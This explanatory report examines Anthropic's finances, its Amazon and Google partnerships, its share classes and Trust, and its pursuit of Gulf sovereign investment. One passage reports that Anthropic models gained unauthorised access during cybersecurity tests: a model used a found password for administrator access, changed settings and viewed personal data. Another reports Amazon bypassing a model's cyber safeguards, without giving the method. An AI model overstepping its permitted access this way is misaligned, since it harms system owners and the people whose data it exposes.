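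If Anthropic stopped releasing new models for two years while its rivals continued, many customers would probably leave, just as the annual bill passed $100 billion. QbitAI reports that Anthropic could not cancel 80% of the $518 billion of commitments listed in the draft prospectus. Mills adds that missing certain payments could put the company in default on other agreements and endanger its access to computing. The contracts therefore leave room for a delay to fix a particular problem, but very little for the open-ended halt that the worst case in *Core views* might require. Anthropic could still halt, but it would probably have to renegotiate the contracts or find investors willing to fund a company that had stopped competing.

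### How sales could press on safety

Commercial pressure would be most damaging if it affected release dates, because every week of testing delays income. A release can also coincide with fundraising, as in early 2025, when Anthropic was preparing to release Claude 3.7 Sonnet while it closed a funding round at more than $60 billion. In the S-1 the company concedes that competition could conflict with safety practices, and that its models may "advance more rapidly" than its ability to develop and check the corresponding safeguards. That admission is useful, but it concerns what might happen. There is no public case of Anthropic's managers overruling a safety finding to meet a release date, which would be direct evidence. The absence is only mildly reassuring, because such a decision could easily stay inside the company.

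There is more evidence about refusals, where Claude declines a request. Refusals annoy paying customers, who may be able to choose another model from a menu. Anthropic has responded to this openly, advertising fewer unnecessary refusals as an improvement when it launched the Claude 3 models in March 2024. It was probably right to, since refusing harmless requests protects nobody. The same commercial pressure could also reduce refusals that do protect people, but the announcement is not evidence that it has.

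Anthropic has also kept limits that an important customer disliked. In February 2026, as Nolan recounts, it refused to let the US government use its models for every lawful purpose, because that would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Claude, and the Department of War labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic won most of its case in a district court in August, but in September a divided appeals panel upheld the designation. The company warns investors that the dispute could lead other customers to delay or abandon purchases. Its refusal is the best evidence that it will give up sales to keep a restriction, though its revenue kept growing despite the lost federal business.

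Enforcing its ordinary rules also costs Anthropic money. It estimates that customers it later found breaking them brought in around $2 billion in the first nine months of 2026. A company under financial strain would be tempted to look for violators less carefully. The estimate shows that Anthropic is looking, but outsiders can't tell how many violators it misses.

Owning shares could influence even staff who never speak to a customer. An employee whose savings are mostly Anthropic stock loses money if a delay or a public warning lowers the price, and so may be a little less willing to believe evidence of danger. There is no public evidence that this has changed a safety decision, but it would be very hard to prove, because people rarely write down their motivated reasoning. The resignation that Semafor reported shows that at least one researcher was willing to leave and criticise the industry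 shortly before the listing, but people who kept quiet would not appear in the news. Some employees are giving away part of their wealth through the donation-matching programme, which suggests that they aren't all trying to get as rich as possible, although those who plan to donate shares still have a reason to want them to be valuable.

Anthropic listed only in November and has yet to publish a full quarter's results as a listed business, so there is no evidence yet of how quarterly reporting affects it. Ingram's *Things to think about as Anthropic stock goes up and/or down* (2026) calls the listing the largest initial share sale in history. Mills describes a long-standing worry among critics that public investors will push Anthropic to outdo its competitors. Those investors can't easily replace the management, because the seven founders together have 50.1% of the votes on most matters and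 the Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect most of the board, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). A falling share price could still hurt, because Anthropic pays its staff partly in shares and may need to sell more of them to pay for computing. Founders with secure control can ignore one bad quarter, but several in a row would make it more expensive to pay staff and raise money for computing.

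### How sales could support safety

Selling to businesses also gives Anthropic reasons to be careful. A company that lets an agent work on its systems for days doesn't want it to delete files, leak customer data or exceed its instructions. The buyer is harmed by such mistakes, and Franzen notes Anthropic's warning that it is still unclear when an agent's actions could legally bind the organisation using it. Buyers will probably become stricter as assignments get longer. Research that makes a model follow instructions more reliably can therefore pay for itself, and some of it may also help prevent worse failures.

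It is less clear that customers punish a company when its models misbehave. Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Mills describes one case where a model used a password it had found to get administrator access, then changed system settings and viewed someone's personal information. Anthropic found no evidence that the models had pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks. The incidents were public by early September, yet the company's run rate rose by about 14% in October. Perhaps customers judged that accidents in testing didn't bear on their own use, and sales might have risen faster without the incidents, but this is still weak evidence that customers punish unsafe behaviour.

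Buyers also have little reason to pay for protection against harm that falls mostly on other people. A bank may pay extra for an agent that won't lose its records, but it gains almost nothing from reducing the chance that someone else uses the same model to attack a power grid. The damage could be so large that Anthropic, in a passage Nolan quotes, doubts whether "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" could cover it. Customers reward reliability they can see in their own work, which leaves the most serious risks to regulators and the company's judgement.

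Sales pay for research. Kahn reports that in the first half of 2026 Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving customers and $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development. Together these sums are too large to match the quarterly accounts, so the $9.7 billion probably includes the cost of serving customers. If so, development still cost about three times as much as serving customers. Customers are paying for a research programme that no charity could plausibly support. But the figures don't separate safety research from research on making models more capable, and the two use the same computers and many of the same tools. Anthropic could strengthen its case considerably by publishing how much of that computing goes to safety, and whether the share has risen or fallen as revenue has grown.

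## Do Amazon, Google or other shareholders control Anthropic?

Anthropic's seven founders and the Long-Term Benefit Trust control the company. Amazon and Google paid for much of its computing before it had many customers, and both are still among its largest shareholders. Together they own 28% of Anthropic, but their shares carry no vote on ordinary matters. They do have influence, because they supply chips and datacentres that Anthropic can't easily replace and sell Claude to many of its customers.

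### What the two companies invested

Amazon announced its first investment in Anthropic in September 2023. It paid $1.25 billion at the start, brought the total to $4 billion in March 2024, and promised another $4 billion that November. In April 2026 it added $5 billion and committed to invest up to $20 billion more (Nolan, 2026, *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic*).

Google invested about $300 million in Anthropic in early 2023, agreed that October to invest up to $2 billion more, and added another $1 billion in early 2025. In April 2026 it committed up to $40 billion. Anthropic received $10 billion of that immediately, and the other $30 billion depended on milestones.

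By the time of the listing, Amazon had invested about $18 billion and Google about $23 billion, according to *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Google then bought another $10 billion of shares in the private sale that accompanied the listing. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) explains that this purchase counted towards financing Google had already promised, and reduced what Anthropic could still request from $20 billion to $10 billion.

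Anthropic's final prospectus puts Amazon's stake at 14.6% and Google's at 13.4%. At the offer price, the two stakes were worth about $308 billion, roughly six times what the companies had paid.

Amazon's stake could still grow a lot. Amazon put some of its early money into convertible notes. *Anthropic, Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) calculates that these turn into shares at about $3.37 each, against an offer price of $83. Only some of the notes converted at the listing, because Amazon has agreed not to convert any that would take it above 12% of Anthropic. (Its 14.6% stake already appears to exceed that, so the cap presumably uses a wider count of shares.) If every note converted, Amazon would own 23.6% of the company, though the new shares would have no votes either.

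### How the money comes back

Much of what Amazon and Google invest returns to them as payment for computing. Suppose Amazon buys $5 billion of new Anthropic shares, and Anthropic spends the money on Amazon's servers. Amazon gets its cash back, records $5 billion of cloud sales, and keeps the shares. If running the servers cost Amazon $3 billion, it effectively paid $3 billion for the shares. Anthropic gets computing it might not otherwise have afforded, and its existing shareholders own a smaller part of the company.

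Critics worry that such deals make demand look stronger than it is, since some of Amazon's cloud sales are funded with Amazon's own money. That fairly describes Anthropic's early years. Its revenue for 2023 and 2024 totaled $427 million, so customers could have paid for only a small part of its computing.

That description is much less accurate now. Amazon's investment could reach $33 billion, counting $8 billion from 2023 and 2024, $5 billion from April 2026 and the further $20 billion. In April, Anthropic promised to buy more than $100 billion of Amazon's chips and cloud services over ten years. The final prospectus gives the minimum as $110 billion between May 2026 and April 2036, which Anthropic must pay "regardless of actual usage". The whole $33 billion would cover only 30% of that. Anthropic had probably spent the first $8 billion before the contract began, and the remaining $25 billion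 would cover 23%.

Anthropic must therefore pay Amazon at least $77 billion with money from customers and other investors. The bill averages $11 billion a year, or about 16% of annualized third-quarter revenue, which looks affordable. Amazon's investment resembles a large discount for a customer that has promised to keep buying for a decade, except that Amazon receives shares in return.

Google's position is similar. It has invested about $33 billion so far, and Anthropic must spend at least $121.3 billion with Google between April 2026 and July 2033. That is about $16.5 billion a year, one and a half times what Anthropic owes Amazon. These contracts give Amazon and Google a claim on Anthropic's future income that doesn't depend on owning shares.

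### What the competition authorities found

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) examined Anthropic's partnerships with Amazon and Google in 2024. It can treat an investment as a merger if the investor gains at least "material influence" over the other company's policy and the deal meets a size test. In September it closed the Amazon case because Anthropic's British turnover was below £70 million and the two companies' combined share of the market was too small. It therefore did not need to decide how much influence Amazon had. In November it decided that Google had not acquired material influence.

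The Google decision fits what is known about Google's rights. *anthropic follow the money*, an online compilation of Anthropic's funding, reports from filings in a US antitrust case that Google had no voting rights, no board seat and no right to send a board observer. Google's contract also limits its stake to 15% of the company. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026) reports that if Google's purchase in the November share sale had taken it past that limit, it would have received fewer shares and put the rest of its money into a note.

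The British decisions are weaker evidence about Anthropic today. Its annualised quarterly revenue is now about 175 times its 2024 revenue, so it would almost certainly pass the size test, and its contracts with both companies are far larger.

Staff at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) studied Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic, along with Microsoft's with OpenAI. They reported in January 2025 that such deals could give the cloud companies rights to be consulted and some rights of control or exclusivity, and could require the AI developer to spend much of the investment with its investor. They warned that the deals could make it harder for developers to switch suppliers and could give the investors sensitive technical and commercial information. The staff did not conclude that anyone had broken the law.

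After a court found that Google had illegally monopolised online search, the Justice Department proposed in November 2024 that Google sell its stake in Anthropic. Anthropic objected that a forced sale would hurt it and help larger rivals. In March 2025 the department dropped the demand and asked instead for advance notice of Google's future AI investments.

None of these authorities found that Amazon or Google controlled Anthropic, but only the CMA, in its Google decision, ruled on influence. It did so before most of the money was invested and nearly all of the current computing contracts were signed.

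### Suppliers that are also rivals

Amazon and Google sell their own AI models, Nova and Gemini, to the same kinds of business that buy Claude. Anthropic says in its prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors", and that the resulting conflicts are hard to predict or reduce. Lina Khan, who opened the FTC's study when she chaired the agency, told Axios that the stakes create "the deep kind of conflicts" that had worried regulators.

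Computing is the most obvious source of leverage over Anthropic. The company warns that its cloud providers may put their own needs first, or those of other customers, including competitors in which they have invested. If Google ran short of chips, it would have to choose between Gemini and Anthropic, in which it has only a 13.4% stake. Contracts limit how far Google could favour itself, but they probably can't settle every question about timing or who gets the newest hardware.

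Anthropic also depends on the cloud companies for sales. EconoTimes reports that their marketplaces brought in 11% of Anthropic's revenue in 2023, 32% in 2024 and 47% in 2025. The share was 44%, or nearly $15 billion, in the first nine months of 2026. The cloud companies keep a fee on these sales. According to the prospectus, they can also see Anthropic's prices and commercial terms on their platforms, which would help anyone selling a competing model.

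Anthropic's best protection is that it uses several suppliers. Its minimum payments to Amazon and Google are only about a quarter of its total commitments. Cape Fear Advisors lists about $125 billion of rent to the chip company Broadcom over five years and at least $47 billion to Microsoft. But the suppliers aren't fully independent of each other. A funding announcement on the website of GIC, a Singaporean state investment fund, describes a joint agreement with Google and Broadcom for capacity built on Google's own chips, called TPUs. It also calls Amazon's cloud business Anthropic's "primary cloud provider and training partner".

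The investors would also lose money if they harmed Anthropic. A 10% fall in its value from the offer price would cost Amazon about $16 billion, and Anthropic is also a customer that owes Amazon $110 billion. That makes a deliberate attempt to cripple Anthropic very unlikely, but it offers less protection against smaller forms of pressure, such as hard bargaining over fees or delays in delivering chips.

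Some of the suppliers' contracts reward growth directly. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets. If Anthropic slowed its sales for the sake of safety, it could lose access to some of that money. This is the kind of incentive critics fear, but it has become much smaller. Only $10 billion of Google's financing was still available after the listing, a small amount compared with what the share sales raised. Broadcom offers Anthropic loans for chip rent at 9% compound interest. A loan on those terms grows by more than half in five years if Anthropic repays nothing, so relying heavily on it would make a later slowdown harder. Zinner points out that the existence of such contractual rights doesn't show that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic.

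In June 2026 Amazon drastically affected Anthropic's business without needing a vote or a contract. *The week that changed AI* (Nolan, 2026) describes how Amazon's researchers tested Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had released on 9 June, and found a way around its protections against use in cyberattacks. After Amazon told Anthropic, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the problem on a call with White House officials. They encouraged him to take it to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and he spoke to Bessent the same day. By the following evening, the government had imposed export controls that led Anthropic to withdraw its most powerful models.

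Jassy told Bessent that he was also worried about the cyber capabilities of other companies' models. The Straits Times' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government's crackdown* (2026) reports that he was one of several technology leaders to raise concerns that week. It isn't clear that he wanted or expected the controls. The episode shows that a large partner can set off events that seriously harm Anthropic's business. But it is evidence against the claim that investors push Anthropic to neglect safety, because Amazon was complaining that a safeguard had failed.

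### Who has the votes

Anthropic now has five classes of share, which separate ownership from control.

| Class | Main holders | Share of profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other ordinary shareholders | Yes | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote |
| N | Strategic partners, including Amazon and Google | Yes | None, unless the law requires one |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has the only share | No | Elects and removes four of the seven directors |
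| F | A company owned by the seven founders, which has the only share | No | 50.1% of the general vote |
| E | Employees other than the founders | No | Only on certain limited matters |

The general vote elects the three directors whom the Trust doesn't choose and decides most other questions put to shareholders. The founders win it as long as they agree among themselves. Anthropic tells buyers of Class A shares that they generally won't be able to affect the result "regardless of how they vote". Amazon owns 1.94 billion shares, more than the seven founders combined, who have about 240 million each, but it can't vote for directors. If Amazon sold its shares to an unconnected buyer, the shares would become Class A and gain votes, but only within the 49.9%.

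According to *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026), the founders' control depends little on their wealth. They have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity, and could give away 98% without losing their say over the Class F share. Issuing new stock doesn't dilute the share's voting power. The seven founders decide by majority how to vote the share, so none of them controls it alone. If they can't reach a majority, its votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A votes, which in effect lets the public decide. The share lapses if the company that holds it has fewer than three founders left in it for 90 days.

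This control is new. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported before the listing that Anthropic's leaders had never had extra votes, and that the purpose of the extra votes was to protect them from outside shareholders. Under the previous charter, common shareholders elected two directors and investors with voting preferred shares elected one (loops, 2026, *Anthropic's corporate structure*). The founders' share now decides all three seats. The listing therefore took away the one board seat that investors had been able to fill themselves, although critics had expected it to expose Anthropic to investors.

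The Trust's power is separate from the general vote. The Trust can choose four directors, a majority of a full board, and a board can dismiss the chief executive, refuse to approve a budget or delay a release. The founders can't block those choices simply by outvoting the Trust, because the general vote doesn't cover the four seats. But Mowshowitz concludes from the S-1 that the founders and the employees, acting together, can overrule the Trust. That is probably an important reason for Class E, which *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) describes as giving employees a vote on specified protections. Neither Amazon nor Google has a part in this procedure.

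In practice, the founders run Anthropic as long as the Trust's directors don't object, and they need the staff's support to remove that check. If enough founders leave, the Class F share disappears, while the Trust's share continues and has no expiry date. Public shareholders would then elect three directors, and the Trust would still elect four.

### What the directors have to do

Whoever elects them, the directors of a public benefit corporation like Anthropic must balance shareholders' financial interests with the company's public benefit and the interests of the people it affects. This duty is easier to satisfy than it may sound, because Delaware law protects a decision that is informed and free of personal interest, unless no person of sound judgement would approve it. A board that weighed the risks of a dangerous model would therefore have a good defence against shareholders, whether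 it held the model back and lost billions in revenue or released it on schedule.

Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance. In a listed company, they need to own at least 2% of the shares or $20 million worth, whichever is less. At the offer price, $20 million buys about 241,000 Anthropic shares, so many investment funds could qualify. People an AI system might harm cannot sue unless they own that many shares. The law also requires the company to report to shareholders at least every two years on how it has pursued its public benefit.

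The duty mostly allows Anthropic's directors to say openly that they turned down profitable business for the benefit of people other than shareholders, though the law doesn't require them to turn it down. Directors of an ordinary company can also turn down profitable business, but they generally have to justify the decision as good for shareholders in the long run.

### Would the Trust act?

Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal report, calls the Trust opaque but says it can stop company decisions. Popular AI notes that, according to the S-1, the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. Their main power is to appoint and remove directors, so the Trust would have to stop decisions mainly through them. Critics doubt that this power amounts to much and that the trustees would use it for AI safety.

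The Trust has been slow to use even that power. When loops described the board in early October 2026, it had six directors for seven seats. The Trust had chosen Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former Microsoft executive; and Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis. Its fourth seat had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May. The other three directors were Dario and Daniela Amodei and Yasmin Razavi, whom the preferred shareholders had elected. In a tie, Dario Amodei would cast the deciding vote unless he had a conflict of interest. If the board had split along those lines over delaying a model, management would have won. The Trust's directors had outnumbered the others for less than two months, from when Narasimhan joined in April until Kreps resigned.

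The Trust could have ended this situation by filling the seat, so the vacancy reflects its urgency more than its legal power. That power also has limits. Zinner notes that one of the Trust's four seats requires additional approval, so the Trust might have a free choice of only three. When Anthropic announced the Trust in 2023, it also said that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. loops found no such override in the charter and supposed that it was in the trust agreement, which Anthropic hadn't published. Anthropic also hadn't published a voting agreement that might restrict the Trust's choice of directors. Outsiders could hardly judge how independent the Trust was without reading both agreements.

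Mowshowitz objects to the Trust's membership, writing that it "continues to look like a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Its chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. Richard Fontaine heads a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke used to chair the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs is a Harvard physicist who advises the government on security. The fifth seat is vacant. None of the four made a career in AI safety research, although Anthropic says it intends the Trust to include such expertise. The first trustees, in 2023, included Paul Christiano, a leading researcher on making AI systems follow human intentions, but he left in 2024 for a government post. Trustees choose their own successors and serve one-year terms that they can renew without limit, so a gap in expertise could last.

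A defender of the Trust can reply that its members don't need to evaluate models themselves, since they can consult specialists. They need to recognise when a company is fooling itself, find directors who will ask hard questions, and be willing to annoy powerful people. Bernanke and Fontaine have relevant experience, and trustees with established careers and no financial interest in Anthropic have little to fear from its managers. According to loops, the Trust must receive advance notice of certain events, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model, which gives it a chance to act beforehand.

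This is a reasonable argument for having generalists on the Trust, but a weak argument for having only generalists. The hardest decisions would probably involve disputed technical evidence, with Anthropic's researchers on both sides. Trustees who can't judge that evidence may defer to management. Appointing a safety researcher to the vacant place would answer much of the objection with little downside. There is also no public case of the Trust or its directors blocking something management wanted, so the Trust's willingness to do so is untested.

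OpenAI's experience suggests that formal power may not be enough to control a company. In November 2023 its non-profit board, which had full legal control, dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Microsoft, which had invested billions but had no vote on the board, offered to hire Altman and any staff who followed him, and nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

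Anthropic's Trust has some advantages over that board. The company has several large partners instead of one, and its staff may be more sympathetic to a decision made for safety. But they also own shares, and Amazon and Google could presumably make an offer like Microsoft's. If the Trust's directors tried to stop a profitable release against the founders' wishes, the outcome would depend heavily on whether the staff believed the danger was real.

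## What did the 2025 memo say, and what Gulf money followed?

Amazon and Google are American companies that invested in Anthropic partly to win it as a customer. Investment from the state funds of Qatar and Abu Dhabi raises a different problem, because Anthropic says democracies must lead in AI and neither place is a democracy. Dario Amodei defended seeking Gulf money in a message to staff in July 2025. By then Abu Dhabi owned part of the company, through a sale from which Anthropic received no money.

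### The FTX shares

The cryptocurrency exchange FTX bought a large stake in Anthropic in 2021 and went bankrupt the following year. By early 2024 the managers of its estate were selling the stake, nearly 8% of Anthropic, to repay FTX's customers and other creditors. CNBC reported that March that Anthropic had ruled out Saudi Arabia as a buyer on national security grounds. It did not object to Mubadala, a sovereign wealth fund owned by the government of Abu Dhabi, the richest emirate in the United Arab Emirates (UAE).

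The largest buyer was ATIC Third International Investment Company, an Emirati subsidiary of Mubadala, which paid about $500 million. The first of two sales raised $884 million, which Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* wrongly gives as the proceeds from the whole stake. ATIC bought more than half of the shares in that first sale and just over a third of the whole stake. The proceeds went to FTX's estate.

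DAMAC, a private Dubai property group, also bought some of FTX's Anthropic shares, paying $50 million for about 1.67 million of them, according to Gulf News' *How a late-night call made Sajwani $3b on Anthropic*. Its chairman, Hussain Sajwani, had a couple of hours to decide after a phone call at 11:30pm. He says he has added to the investment in every funding round since.

In 2024, Anthropic reportedly refused money from Saudi Arabia. It changed course in 2025, when it decided to ask Gulf governments for money itself. Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026) is a little too broad in reporting that Anthropic at first ruled out the region's money on national security and moral grounds and then backtracked.

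### What rivals had by mid-2025

In January 2025 OpenAI announced Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion on datacentres in the United States. One of its first backers was MGX, a state-backed investment firm from Abu Dhabi. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic Deals Power Abu Dhabi’s $100 Billion AI Bet* (2026) traces MGX to 2023, when the release of ChatGPT persuaded Abu Dhabi that it needed a dedicated AI fund. Mubadala and G42, an Emirati AI company, launched MGX in 2024. Its chairman is Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser.

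President Trump toured Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the UAE in May 2025. The heads of several American technology companies joined him, but Anthropic's leaders did not. During the tour, the American and Emirati governments announced a site for AI datacentres in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts, about the output of five large nuclear reactors. OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia and G42 are leading a project there called Stargate UAE.

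Anthropic had wanted Washington to keep large datacentres out of the Gulf. It had supported a Biden administration rule that would have limited exports of advanced chips to most countries, including the Gulf states, but the Trump administration scrapped the rule that same month. By July, Anthropic had lost the argument, and its main rival had Gulf money and the prospect of computing power in the region.

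### The memo

Amodei told staff in a message that Anthropic would seek investment from the UAE and Qatar. He posted it on the company's Slack on 20 July 2025, according to Oladimeji (2025) in *Anthropic to Seek Gulf state Investments*. Wired obtained the message and published extracts that month.

He began by writing that the Middle East had "easily $100B or more" of capital, and that without access to it Anthropic would find it "substantially harder to stay on the frontier". Four months earlier, investors had valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion, less than the capital he described. His fairly modest claim that staying on the frontier would be harder without this money is easier to defend than a claim that it would be impossible, but it is also much harder to check afterwards.

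Amodei accepted that the investments would enrich "dictators". The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding* quotes him calling this "a real downside" that he was "not thrilled about". But he thought "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was too difficult a principle for running a business. He was probably right, since any company with publicly traded shares will have some owners it dislikes. Few critics were asking for anything so strict, though, and a company can tolerate objectionable shareholders without recruiting them.

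Amodei then distinguished accepting investment from giving up control of AI hardware. Anthropic had opposed large training clusters in the Middle East, and chip sales to China, because a government that controls chips and datacentres, the supply chain of AI, could use them to gain military dominance or leverage over democracies. Shareholders get a share of the profits, but owning stock doesn't let them seize a datacentre or copy a model. Amodei therefore wanted purely financial investment, with the computing kept outside the region.

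Amodei conceded that the separation might not hold, because an investor with no formal rights can still have "some soft power" over a company that hopes it will invest again. For example, a fund that invests $1 billion this year and hints at $5 billion next year could ask the company to consider a datacentre in its country without making any threat. He worried that the largest investments might depend on Anthropic agreeing to such requests. He proposed to find out how much Anthropic could raise without agreeing, which he guessed was still many billions, and to hold firm if investors asked for more.

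Under the heading "Erosion of Standards", Amodei wrote that Anthropic had fought against big datacentres in the Middle East because, without a central authority to block them, companies would enter a "race to the bottom" in which each gained by getting closer to the region's governments. Anthropic had failed to stop that race and was now at a disadvantage, so it wanted to recover some lost ground while remaining less objectionable than its competitors. This is the race to the top in reverse, because rivals' behaviour was pulling Anthropic part of the way towards them.

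The last drawback was "Comms Headaches". Amodei expected accusations of hypocrisy, and he complained that the media and the outside world were "very stupid" and always looking for it. He argued that it is consistent for a company to want a practice banned for everyone and then reluctantly take it up if the ban fails.

The memo is better evidence of Amodei's thinking than a press release would be, because he admitted things that a communications department would not have approved. But he was also trying to persuade employees, many of whom had joined because of Anthropic's stated principles, and he would have struggled to do so without acknowledging the moral cost.

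### Who invested, and when

Qatar invested first, through its sovereign wealth fund, the Qatar Investment Authority (QIA), which manages more than $580 billion. Darasha reports that the QIA joined Anthropic's September 2025 funding round, less than two months after the memo, and both 2026 rounds.

| Date | What Anthropic raised | QIA | MGX |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | $13 billion | First investment | No announced part |
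| February 2026 | $30 billion | Took part | One of the co-leads |
| May 2026 | $65 billion | Took part | A "significant investor", but not a lead |
| November 2026 | $93.5 billion in the public offering, including shares sold by existing holders | Unknown | Bought more shares |

The National (2026) quotes Anthropic's February statement, which lists MGX among the firms leading the round. Lead investors usually negotiate the terms and invest more than the others. GIC (2026), a co-lead of the May round, published that round's announcement, which includes MGX in a longer list of significant investors. The National (2026) reports that MGX said it was excited to support Anthropic's "continued investment in safety and interpretability research". This is weak evidence of MGX's priorities, since Darasha's account of the round's purposes has almost the same wording.

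Neither fund has published what it paid. Shortly before the February round, Bloomberg Law's *MGX Said to Near Investment in Anthropic’s $20 Billion Fundraise* (2026) reported that MGX was in talks to provide "hundreds of millions of dollars". After the announcement, MENA TECH reported that the final amount was still unknown. If the early report was right, MGX supplied at most about 3% of the $30 billion round.

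After the listing, an MGX spokesperson told Bloomberg that the firm had an unrealised gain of about $20 billion at the first day's closing price of $97.17, according to Varghese's *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain*. The stake is worth that gain plus whatever MGX paid, so MGX must hold at least 206 million shares, or about 1.5% of those outstanding. That is about a tenth the size of Amazon's holding, but it makes MGX one of Anthropic's largest institutional investors, excluding strategic partners and founders, according to 界面's Chinese news report *Anthropic创纪录IPO助阿布扎比AI投资机构MGX浮盈200亿美元* (2026).

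A gain that large is hard to explain from the 2026 rounds. Anthropic's fully diluted value rose about 4.6-fold between the February round and the first day's close, so $900 million invested in February would have become at most $4.2 billion. To make the rest of the gain from the May round, MGX would have needed to invest around $20 billion, nearly a third of the round's total. That seems very unlikely for a firm that wasn't a co-lead.

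MGX had probably bought most of its shares much earlier and more cheaply. Varghese reports that it already held a stake when it co-led the February round, but EnterpriseAM's *MGX backs Anthropic* called QIA the only Middle Eastern backer known before that round. The FTX shares are an obvious candidate for the earlier stake, since Mubadala owned the firm that bought them and is also one of MGX's founders. By the Forbes estimate that Gulf News cites, DAMAC's FTX shares are now worth about 28 times what it paid. At the same multiple, the Emirati purchase of about $500 million would be worth $14 billion, which would account for roughly two-thirds of MGX's gain.

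If those shares did pass to MGX, most of Abu Dhabi's profit comes from a purchase that was made before the memo and gave Anthropic no money. If Mubadala kept them, the emirate's total gain is well above $20 billion. Either way, the investment has enriched undemocratic rulers, as Amodei predicted, but his decision to seek their money may account for only the smaller part of their gain.

### What rights the funds have

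EnterpriseAM pointed out in February that a board seat would give MGX unprecedented access to one of the world's leading AI companies. There is no sign that MGX got a seat, and none of the six directors in October 2026 represented a Gulf fund.

MGX doesn't have much voting power either. Even if its whole stake is in Class A shares, it has only 1% to 2% of the general vote, which the founders control. QIA's share is unknown.

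Investors in private companies often negotiate other rights, such as regular financial information or a non-voting observer at board meetings. Anthropic hasn't said whether either Gulf fund had such rights before the listing, or whether any survived it. Information could matter more than votes here because MGX also owns stakes in OpenAI and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which is now part of SpaceX. Varghese reports that MGX has made five follow-on investments in OpenAI and co-led its $122 billion round. An investor with confidential information about several rivals can compare their finances and plans, which the rivals themselves can't do.

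MGX may also be less inclined to press Anthropic for a datacentre because it owns shares in all three companies. EnterpriseAM describes it as a neutral investor and partner to all, a reputation it would put at risk by pressuring one of them. The UAE is also already getting a datacentre from OpenAI and its partners, though pressure on Anthropic could grow if Abu Dhabi stopped getting what it wants elsewhere.

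### Have the memo's limits held?

As of early December 2026, there is no public sign that Anthropic trains models in the Gulf or has leased a large datacentre there. Its biggest known computing contracts are with American companies. Not all of those suppliers' sites are publicly known, but a training site of several gigawatts would be very hard to hide. On the evidence so far, Anthropic has kept the most important limit in the memo.

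MGX and its partners, including the investment firm BlackRock, have bought Aligned Data Centers, an American operator, in a deal estimated at $40 billion. If Anthropic rented space in Aligned's American datacentres, it would be paying a company partly owned by Abu Dhabi. Nothing suggests that it does, and the memo's main fear would hardly apply, since an Emirati ruler can't send soldiers into an American datacentre. But accepting Gulf investment is harder to separate from relying on Gulf-owned datacentres when the same investor funds AI companies and buys datacentres.

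Anthropic hasn't softened its position on chips for China, and it argued for export restrictions again in a policy paper in May 2026. Its position on the Gulf sounds milder than before. In the memo Amodei recalled pushing hard to keep big datacentres out of the Middle East, whereas in his January 2026 essay he advised only "caution". The change could reflect the Gulf investments, or just that construction was already under way. A useful test would be whether Anthropic publicly opposes the next large shipment of chips to the UAE.

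No Saudi fund appears among the investors Anthropic has named. Fortune (2026) reports that HUMAIN, an AI company backed by Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund, put $3 billion into the $20 billion round of a competitor, xAI, in February 2026 and held SpaceX shares after xAI and SpaceX later merged.

Indirect Saudi investment is harder to rule out. Sajwani holds part of his Anthropic stake through a fund run by Lightspeed Venture Partners, an American venture capital firm, so an announcement naming only Lightspeed would not reveal his investment. A Saudi investor could have invested the same way. The listing has also made this limit almost impossible to enforce, because anybody with a brokerage account can now buy Anthropic's shares. Large investment managers must report their American shareholdings every quarter, and the first reports that could include Anthropic are due in mid-February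 2027. They should show whether the Saudi fund has bought shares directly, and may also show whether QIA added to its stake.

The listing also reduced investors' soft power over Anthropic. Anthropic named no Gulf fund among the buyers in the private sale that accompanied the public offering. Bloomberg reported that investors had ordered nearly seven times as many shares as the public offering contained. With that much demand for its stock, Anthropic can turn down an investor who wants a favour, and it no longer depends on a few private funds for its next round. Its computing commitments of about $900 billion could still force it to raise more money. If share prices were low at the time, a fund with $580 billion would be attractive again, and Amodei's promise to hold firm would be harder to keep than it has been so far.

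The investment agreements with QIA and MGX aren't public, so outsiders can't check whether the promise has been tested. Perhaps the funds asked for datacentres and Anthropic refused, or perhaps they never asked. A refusal would be much better evidence that Anthropic will keep the promise.

### The criticism in 2026

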